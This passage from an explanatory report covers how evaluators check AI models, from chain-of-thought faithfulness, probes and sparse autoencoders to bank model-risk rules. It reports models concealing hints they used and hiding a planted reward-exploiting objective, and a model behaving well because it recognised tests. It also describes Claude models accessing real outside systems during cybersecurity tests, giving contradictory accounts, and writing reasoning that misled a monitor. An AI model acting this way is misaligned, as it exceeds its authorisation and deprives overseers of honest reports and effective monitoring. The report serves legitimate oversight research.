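The easiest evidence to obtain is a self-explanation, the model's own account of how it reached its answer. Many current models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and an evaluator can read it. If the lender's model recommends a refusal and its chain of thought discusses only income and debt, the lender would like to conclude that nothing else affected the recommendation.

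Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested this kind of conclusion with planted hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used a simple procedure:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. The hint might be a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, or information that someone had supposedly obtained without permission.
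3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Because the researchers had added the hint, they knew it had probably caused the switch, whatever the model wrote. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in an average of 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing a wrong option that a hint had marked. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

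Given these rates, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a factor is only weak evidence that the factor had no effect. Suppose 10% of the lender's recommendations depend on a loan officer's casual remark, which the model should ignore, and the chain of thought gives the remark as a reason in 25% of those cases and 1% of the others. A mention raises the probability that the remark mattered from 10% to about 74%, while the lack of one lowers it only to about 8%.

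Other tests of faithfulness alter the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut a chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, the answer did not depend on that half. The results varied with the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a model that passes on arithmetic may fail on loan files.

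An evaluator who has no particular hint to test can look for contradictions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats a model's reasoning as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. The lender could ask whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B, then whether B is a better risk than A. If the model answered "yes" to both and gave sensible reasons each time, that would show that at least one set of reasons did not determine its answer. Models that write long chains of thought generally did better on the paper's tests, but were still not entirely faithful.

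*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, objects that a model can use a hint without working anything out, so it can easily leave the hint unmentioned. If a task is too hard for a model to do without written steps, the steps have to contain some of the real computation. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can identify the properties of a model's behaviour that matter, such as whether it will cause harm. A chain of thought can leave out a great deal and still reveal a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than reading actions and answers alone. But *Lie to Me* cites research in which models appeared faithful and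 were still hard to monitor, because their reasoning left out key factors.

### Why written reasoning may become less informative

The objection about hard tasks depends on models needing to write their steps down, and they need to less and less. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the chain of thought. Based on these two indirect measures of monitorability, the researchers expect that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

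The evidence looked better in March 2026, when OpenAI found that frontier models were surprisingly poor at controlling their chains of thought, and that this control decreased with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage. By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, had found that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

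Training may be able to slow or reverse a loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them because earlier training had taught it to evade a monitor. It also helped on models that nobody had tampered with. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so it does not directly teach a model to fool one. But a chain of thought can predict an answer very well without naming what caused it, so a team using this method would still need hint tests.

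### Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

The alternative is to look inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its *activation*. Evaluators have several ways to turn these numbers into something a person can read.

A *probe* tests for one concept that the evaluator has chosen. To find out whether its model registers an applicant's nationality, the lender would:

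1. Collect texts that reveal a given nationality and similar texts that do not.
2. Run the model on each text and record the activation a at one layer.
3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that the formula below gives a probability near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second.
4. Test the formula on texts from a different source.

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

A probe takes little compute, so the lender could run it on every file the model reads. As with TCAV, the two groups of examples must differ only in the concept, or the probe may learn something else, such as the length of the texts. The lender still needs to intervene, for example by removing the direction w from the activation and checking whether the recommendation changes.

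A *sparse autoencoder* is for evaluators who do not know which concepts to look for. It is a small extra network that rewrites an activation of N numbers as a longer list of M features, most of which are zero at any one time:

f = max(0, Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d f + b_d

The first line turns the activation into features, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from them. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

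‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises having many active features. A layer with 4,000 numbers might get 60,000 features, of which perhaps a hundred are active on a given token. The evaluator, or usually another language model, then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "foreign passport". To test a label, the evaluator can *steer* the model by adding the feature's direction to the activation or subtracting it, then read what the model writes.

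Each stage can go wrong. The autoencoder never rebuilds the activation exactly, and what it misses may be the part that matters. A label based on the strongest examples may also be wrong for the weaker ones, which are far more common.

An *attribution graph* goes further and traces how features produce a particular answer. Anthropic's researchers build one in roughly these steps:

1. Train sparse features that imitate the hard-to-read parts of the network, and substitute them for those parts.
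2. Run a prompt and note which features are active, along with an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Hold fixed the model's choice of which earlier tokens to draw on, so that each feature's direct effect on a later one is its activity multiplied by a weight.
4. Delete the weak links and group features with similar meanings.
5. Suppress or swap a group in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

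In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph ran from Dallas to a group of features for Texas, and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answer in this way.

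The same paper contains an example of an unfaithful self-explanation. The model added 36 and 59 correctly. When the researchers asked how, it described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the one. But the graph showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. The model had probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations while developing its own method for doing it.

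Attribution graphs take a lot of work, and the researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because step 3 fixes which earlier tokens the model draws on, a graph also cannot explain why the model drew on one passage of a loan file rather than another.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted a motive instead of a cue. Reinforcement learning often relies on a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people will like and that has quirks. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing such quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to avoid admitting that it did. It also began to exploit quirks they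 had left out of this second stage, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model and not just a list of habits.

Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed.

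Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped, because a team could take a feature that was active during suspicious answers and find the training documents that activated it most. Some of the successful methods did not use the model's internals. For example, the model had been trained to conceal its objective when replying as the assistant, so auditors could get it to reveal more by having it write the user's side of a conversation.

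The exercise is good evidence that an audit can find a hidden objective, but weaker evidence about which kind of access made the difference. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, and searching the data for odd documents is a powerful method by itself. Even if access made no difference, a single failure among four teams had a 1 in 4 chance of falling on the team with the least access. All the teams studied the same faulty model, so the exercise did not measure how often such a team would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

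*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 language models. Each has a planted behaviour of one of 14 kinds, such as flattering the user or favouring a political side in secret, which it does not disclose when asked. An automated investigator, itself a language model, examines each one with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that generated many varied prompts and collected the answers. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the investigator, which might not use them or might misread their output. Similarly, heat maps for image classifiers with planted faults contained more information than people could use. The method of planting a behaviour also strongly affected whether the investigator found it, so a detection rate for one kind of planted fault may not apply to faults that arise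 by accident.

Audits may become harder for developers to carry out. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews and a literature review to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation are likely to change. They concluded that the foundations of all three were likely to erode without intervention.

### Checking whether a model recognised a test

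Developers publish a *system card* with a new model, which describes the tests they ran before release. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports evidence from inside the model that was used to check the assumption that tests resemble real use. The model had behaved very well in tests of misconduct, but it had sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved well because it thought it was being tested.

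The model's remarks could not show whether it behaved well because it recognised the tests, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for directions in the model's activations that represented an artificial or staged situation. When they suppressed these directions and ran the tests again, the model misbehaved more often in some of them. They inferred that recognising the tests had caused part of the model's good behaviour. The intervention is stronger evidence for this than the model's remarks could be.

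However, any strong interference with a network can make it behave worse, so the effect needs to be compared with that of suppressing unrelated directions at the same strength. The directions may also represent more than their labels indicate. A direction for "this situation is staged" could overlap with one for "something here is suspicious", and the model may misbehave because suppressing the first also weakens the second.

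*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change of direction at Google DeepMind, presents Anthropic's experiment as one of the case studies that persuaded the speaker.

More recent system cards also report on the quality of the model's explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Buyers who want to rely on a model's written reasoning should look for these results first, because they show how far to trust a chain of thought from that model when it reveals no problems.

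### The case against sparse autoencoders

By early 2025, sparse autoencoders had become the most popular tool for looking inside language models. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports how Google DeepMind's team tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Probes limited to a small number of autoencoder features did clearly worse on those new kinds of prompts, and training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

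A second problem is that the features can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The standard automatic score for how well a label fits its feature was similar for random and trained models. Text has structure, and some of it remains after passing through a random network, so a feature that responds to passports may reflect the word "passport" in the input rather than anything the model has learned. A label that fits well is therefore weak evidence that training produced the feature, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. To support that conclusion, it needs a comparison with a random network or an intervention.

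The interventions are unreliable too. Lee and colleagues, whose standards for claims about mechanisms would rule out many of these findings, collect several results on steering. The same adjustment can work well on one input and fail or have side effects on another. One feature may affect several behaviours, and several features may affect the same one, so there is no principled way to identify the real cause. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. In one case, researchers used conversational data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. The lender would have the same trouble with a "nationality" feature from a public autoencoder, because loan files may not resemble its training text.

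Defenders reply that detecting harmful prompts was the wrong test, because a probe is bound to be hard to beat when an evaluator already has labelled examples of a concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that autoencoders are useful when nobody knows what to look for, as in the hidden-objective audit. Reserving autoencoders for this kind of search is reasonable, and it matches how evaluators should use heat maps for classifiers. It also makes autoencoders harder to assess, since a search for unknown concepts has no obvious success rate. Work on autoencoders continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes a new variant and calls them a valuable tool.

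Another response is to stop seeking a complete account of how a model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that the DeepMind team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on particular safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not write about and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Two reasons for the change are that monitorability is declining and that investigations of real incidents often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

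### When the tests were not isolated

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, which was false because the test environment was misconfigured. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines three of the incidents in depth to investigate why the models did not stop.

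The false process assumption explains how the models could reach real systems, but their conduct had two possible explanations. They may have mistaken the systems for part of the exercise, as the instructions implied, in which case the test environment was the main thing to fix. Or they might have continued even without that mistake, in which case the models needed fixing too.

At the end of July, Anthropic favoured the first explanation because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

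Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning revealed an unchecked assumption that it had permission to act. The model wrote that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed it to proceed. When researchers replayed parts of the record with added clues that nobody had given permission, the model proceeded much less often, which confirmed that the assumption affected its behavior.

The reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 was much less helpful. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the record to fresh copies of the model, without the history, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. But the original had not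 merely left the question open, since it described the evidence as simulated in 72% of its actions.

The researchers then edited the record shortly before a harmful decision and ran the model again from that point. The model's reasoning noted that the target might be real in about 11% of replays with no edit and 88% of replays with stronger signs that it was real. Yet the model took steps outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with either version. This is strong evidence against the July diagnosis, but a more explicit edit did change the model's behavior. When the researchers added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

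The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing seems to have mattered more than any belief about its surroundings. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

The model's answers about its actions depended on how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases when asked normally and in 27% when they presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When it conceded some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. These answers contradicted one another, so at least some of them cannot have been honest reports.

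The internal evidence was weak. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Words of doubt, such as "perhaps", registered at 11.6% of positions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated and at 8.2% in a matched comparison, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. The other tool was a *natural language autoencoder*, for which Anthropic trains Claude to translate activations into readable text. Of 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) produced a translation suggesting that the surroundings were real. The translations can be made up, and the 19% means little without knowing how often they would suggest the same about a model that really was in a simulation. Some translations also described the model as building a justification for continuing, but Anthropic points out that this may only describe the text, because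 the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

An unreleased research model provided a contrast. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and later stopped when it recognised a real company. Researchers replayed the moment of recognition with different sentences at the start of the model's reasoning:

| Sentence placed in the reasoning | Replays in which the model stood down within ten turns |
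|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| A neutral sentence | 14% |
| The surroundings are simulated | 0% |
| The surroundings are real | 100% |

So this model's written conclusion about reality could determine what happened next. But the 5.5% figure also shows that the good outcome on record was probably lucky, which reading the original reasoning would not have revealed.

In the assessment, Anthropic's researchers still trust chains of thought and answers to questions the most, because they have the most experience interpreting them, and are less certain about replays and internal evidence. Familiarity is a poor reason to prefer the evidence that had misled them in July. A better reason for caution about replays is that an edited record may look unnatural, and a model replayed from the middle may continue the misbehaviour already in the record. This applies less to comparisons between two edited versions,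 and the assessment also expresses the most confidence in such comparisons.

Written reasoning can mislead automatic monitors as well as people. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews records afterwards, on the three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning's references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as harmless. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The research model's reasoning, by contrast, helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. An organisation that uses such monitors could run them with and without the reasoning, and investigate any large difference.

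The models' reasoning might also have exposed the false assumption about isolation. Mythos 5 wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet", but decided one step later that it was probably a simulation. Anyone reading that remark at the time could have tested the connection. Anthropic instead found the incidents afterwards by searching its records for signs of internet access. The first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one incident. A later search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

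To learn where the biased reasoning came from, Anthropic compared versions of Mythos 5 with different training. Some training tasks teach a model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The company had left early versions of these tasks out of the final model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a broader set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased, the midway copy had a median score of 6, the released model 4 and the version with the extra tasks 2. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the problem, but it has not found a single root cause.

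None of Anthropic's tests before release had revealed how serious the problem was. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was real and that it was simulated. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result cannot show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

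## How organisations run the checks and keep what they learn

Anthropic could withdraw its July diagnosis because it had kept records of the incidents and could replay them with edits. Ordinary practice is harder to observe, and most of the evidence comes from interviews, small surveys, and bank regulators' guidance for model validators.

### Who uses explanations, and for what

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at around thirty organisations. About twenty of them were data scientists who did not yet use explanations but wanted them for debugging, monitoring, internal audits and answering customers. In the organisations that already used explanations, the main users were the engineers who built the models, and they mostly used explanations to check a model before release.

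One company in the study helps financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. Its routine runs roughly as follows:

1. Data scientists train a model until it is accurate enough.
2. Risk analysts run stress tests.
3. Loan officers and other decision-makers look through the model's outputs and decide whether to override them.
4. The company computes Shapley values.
5. Before launch, risk analysts review these values to confirm that the model uses the features a person would use.

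The last step tests whether the explanation matches the analysts' intuition. This could catch a model that relied on an applicant's record number, but the health-cost algorithm would have passed because its inputs all looked sensible. The company also found that LIME's explanations often failed to match intuition. Bhatt and colleagues cite research that attributes such instability to LIME's random sampling, but a fault in the models could also have caused the mismatch.

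Another company, which detects drivers' facial expressions, found that its detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. Engineers could spot this in a few videos but not across 100 million frames. They considered grouping the heat maps, much as SpRAy does, but someone would still have had to label the groups by hand.

A more recent survey gives some numbers. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Respondents could choose several answers to each question:

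| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What was the goal? | Understand patterns in the data | 58.8% |
| | Increase trust | 58.8% |
| | Debug or improve the model | 52.9% |
| | Comply with regulations | 8.8% |
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
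| | Ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| | Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| | Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| | Did not check, but they matched expectations | 14.7% |
| | Did not check, and unsure whether they were correct | 8.8% |

The last two rows cover the eight respondents (23.5%) who had not checked whether their explanations were faithful. The true share among practitioners could be quite different. Even with a random sample of 34, it could be anywhere from about 12% to 40%, and this sample was not random. Twenty-four of the respondents were academics and only six worked in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

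About three quarters of the respondents said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. But 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so at least some of those who said so had no good way to tell whether they were right.

People who work with text seem less satisfied with explanation methods. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, contacted 94 specialists and interviewed 15, of whom 73% were dissatisfied with the methods they used. The interviewees too found it hard to judge an explanation's quality. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a method can help someone who still thinks poorly of it, and both samples are small.

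Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. Even the teams that ran personalised recommendations seldom made explanation a priority, because daily operations came first. A few had built internal visual tools that helped engineers discuss the system with the newsroom. This is a modest use of explanation, but it can help because editors know things about the news that are missing from the model's data.

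### Conceptual soundness and effective challenge

Banks work from more formal guidance. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a document known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 they replaced it, together with a third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new text, SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both versions divide validation into the same three parts:

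- *Conceptual soundness* is whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data are justified for its purpose.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what happened.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

The asthma example shows why the first part has to be separate. The pneumonia model would have passed an outcomes analysis, since its predictions matched the recorded deaths. To reject it for admission decisions, a validator would have had to ask whether death rates would stay the same under a new treatment policy.

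*Effective challenge* is critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve says these people need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. An explanation can help an expert criticise the model by providing something specific to dispute, but it doesn't give them independence or standing. If a validator reports to the head of the team that built the model, a heat map centred on the glare may end up in an appendix rather than lead to a change.

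The guidance also encourages users to question a model, particularly when its results are unexpected. Loan officers and nurses may be the only ones who know how staff really fill in a form.

### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 refers directly to explanation once. Validators usually assess conceptual soundness by examining the theory behind a model, but the agencies think "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. Benchmarking is the weaker of the two at finding false assumptions, because models that learned from the same pneumonia records will probably all rate asthma as protective. A faithful explanation could at least draw attention to that pattern, but the guidance does not describe how to establish that an interpretability measure is faithful.

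The same reform removed a more specific instruction. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change to national banks, the OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The handbook had told validators of hard-to-evaluate models to decide whether the level of explainability suited the model's use. SR 26-2 mentions the tool but does not repeat that instruction.

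In other changes, the agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they set no fixed interval for validation. In urgent cases, they let a bank use a model before validating it, with tighter limits or closer monitoring in the meantime. They also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a bank can still face action if poor management of its models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

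American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says that SR 11-7 was a defence against the risk of using bad models, whereas SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models.

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers a bank's model for predicting loan defaults, but not a language model that reads loan files and recommends a decision. The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems themselves, and in April they planned to ask the industry for information about its use of AI.

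Supervisors began asking banks about AI before a complete set of rules existed. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that federal examiners were doing so in routine examinations by June. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

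Later in the year the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners that applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The OCC uses the term "Super Intelligence" in it for what earlier documents called AI. Examiners are to judge a system mainly by what could go wrong, how much it may do by itself and how closely people oversee it, so a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly.

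### How much explanation to require

The US standards agency, NIST, gives more detailed advice about explanations for any industry. *Measure*, part of the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, recommends using, where possible, models that people can read. Explanations of other models may be inaccurate, so it recommends testing those explanations for properties such as fidelity, consistency and robustness.

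An organisation can test each property. The test for *fidelity*, another word for faithfulness, is an intervention. For *consistency*, the team can repeat the explanation with a different random seed or a retrained copy of the model. For *robustness*, it can make small changes to the input that should not matter. Fidelity has to come first, because an explanation that barely depends on what the model learned, as guided backpropagation sometimes does, can score very well on the other two tests.

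NIST also recommends testing explanations on the people who will use them, checking for changes in the model over time, and using testers from outside the development team. The agency is updating the framework and will revise the playbook afterwards, so the details may change.

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, ask what a regulator should do about a model that nobody can explain well but that performs much better than the alternatives. Banning it could deprive banks of better risk management. They also point out that under the usual rules, banks rate opaque models as riskier and riskier models face stricter requirements, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strictest demands for explanation.

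They propose a limited waiver. Developers would first have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under various conditions. If it were clearly and significantly better, and the gap in explainability were small, the bank could use it with safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, human oversight and an automatic shutdown in extreme situations. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could allow only certain kinds of exposure or set a stricter minimum.

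The case for a waiver depends on whether these safeguards can catch what an explanation would have caught. They probably can if outcomes arrive quickly and the label measures what the bank cares about, as with card fraud that customers report within days. They are much weaker when the label is a bad proxy, as with the health-cost algorithm, where accuracy checks and the doctors' oversight did little. Attributions would not have exposed that fault either, so refusing a waiver would not have solved the problem.

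The trade-off between accuracy and explainability may also be smaller than the proposal implies. Rudin disputes it for tabular data, which most credit models use, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a Canadian report that raises similar doubts. Requiring the bank to compare its model with simpler ones is therefore a sensible first step, since the comparison may show that the bank does not need a waiver.

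Rules outside the United States vary. When Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed them in September 2025, a lack of explainability was one of the factors that made a model complex under the UK's 2023 principles for banks, and so subject to closer attention. In the EU, the results of a bank's capital models have to be "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors had noted that an AI model can break this rule by being right in an unexpected way. Analysts face the same problem when they judge explanations by intuition. Under a Canadian draft, validators had to make sure that the relevant people could understand a model. Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, published the final version the same September, and it takes effect in May 2027.

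Bought-in models are particularly difficult to check. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. The 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity tests and benchmarking for such models. The United Arab Emirates' central bank is stricter, and considers a third-party model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it.

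### Keeping a record of assumptions

SR 26-2 describes a *model inventory*, which lists a bank's models with enough information to understand their risks, and *documentation*, which helps staff track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Neither necessarily shows which assumptions a model depends on, so an organisation also needs a dated entry for each assumption. The team starts the entry by writing down the assumption and a follow-up test before it looks at the explanation, then adds to the entry whenever it learns something.

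Explanation results are useful later only if the team stores them with the exact model version and the settings that produced them. The settings include the reference cases, the random seed and, for SHAP, whether the scores are marginal or conditional. If a feature's score falls from 0.5 to 0.3 between two reviews, nobody can tell without the settings whether the model changed or an analyst updated the software.

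The team should also record the objections it rejected. A reviewer may worry about something the team considers unlikely, and be proved right when circumstances change. A new employee who saw only the final approval would think nobody had ever doubted the assumption.

Overrides and complaints belong in the same entry. NIST recommends keeping statistics on both, along with the decisions to release a model or hold it back. If loan officers overturn 5% of the model's refusals overall but 30% of those for self-employed applicants, they may know something about self-employed income that is missing from the model. The difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the model is at fault, because officers can be wrong too.

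Several models may depend on the same assumption. A lender might use one column of data in models that approve loans, set interest rates and decide which late payers to call. The Federal Reserve warns banks that this kind of shared dependence can affect many models at once. If the entry for each assumption lists every model that relies on it, staff who discover something about one model will know which others to check.

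Finally, the entry needs rules for reopening the question. Reasonable triggers include:

- an alert about a feature that the assumption mentions
- a change in a form, policy or supplier that affects the data
- an incident, or a cluster of overrides or complaints
- a proposal to use the model for a new purpose
- a fixed date, even if nothing else has happened.

A reopened assumption needs to be checked again, but it may still be true. Closing it should require the kind of outside evidence named in the follow-up test, not just a second look at the same chart.

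### One assumption from approval to retraining

The lender with the missing guarantor column, for example, has now added the column and made its trial loans to applicants without a guarantor. Its new entry reads: "Among applicants with two or more missed payments, a guarantor at least halves the odds of default." Halving the odds corresponds to a term of −0.69 in the model, so the lender will accept −0.69 or lower.

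The data include 540 such borrowers with a guarantor, of whom 27 defaulted, and 300 without one, of whom 36 defaulted. If nothing else differs between the groups, the term is

ln( (27/513) / (36/264) ) = −0.95

The assumption passes, but the collections team's manager objects that loan officers used to phone every guarantor, while an automatic system will accept a name on a form. The developers reply that the online form requires proof of the guarantor's income. The reviewers approve the model but leave the objection open, and must revisit it if the form changes or if the share of these applicants who name a guarantor moves by more than 10 percentage points.

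| Date | Event | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | The lender approves version 1 | Term of −0.95, settings, open objection and reopening rules |
| 1 October 2024 | The website team drops the request for proof of income to shorten the form | None, because the team did not know about the record |
| 2 December 2024 | The share of these applicants with a guarantor has risen from 41% to 62% | Alert, and the assumption reopened |
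| 5 December 2024 | Loan officers take over all applications of this kind | Temporary restriction, with the name of the person who ordered it |
| 10 March 2025 | The investigation ends | Results of calls, early repayments and reruns, and the request for proof restored |
| 20 January 2026 | The lender approves version 2 | Old entry closed but not deleted, and new entry opened |

The explanation did not show that anything was wrong. The guarantor term was −0.95 in both March and December because it is a fixed part of the model. The average attribution for guarantors changed only because more applicants named one, and counting those applicants gave the same warning.

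Staff first looked for blank fields and altered codes and found none. Then they read the open objection, asked about the form, and learned what the website team had done. To test whether the change mattered, they phoned 60 guarantors from before it and 60 from after it. Three in the first group and 22 in the second either had too little income to cover the loan or had never agreed to guarantee it.

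Early repayment records supported the same conclusion. Borrowers missed a payment within three months on 20 of the 330 guaranteed loans made before the change (6%) and on 17 of the 130 made after it (13%). The lender also ran the model on those 130 applications with the guarantor removed. The model would have refused 96 of them, so most of these loans had depended on the assumption.

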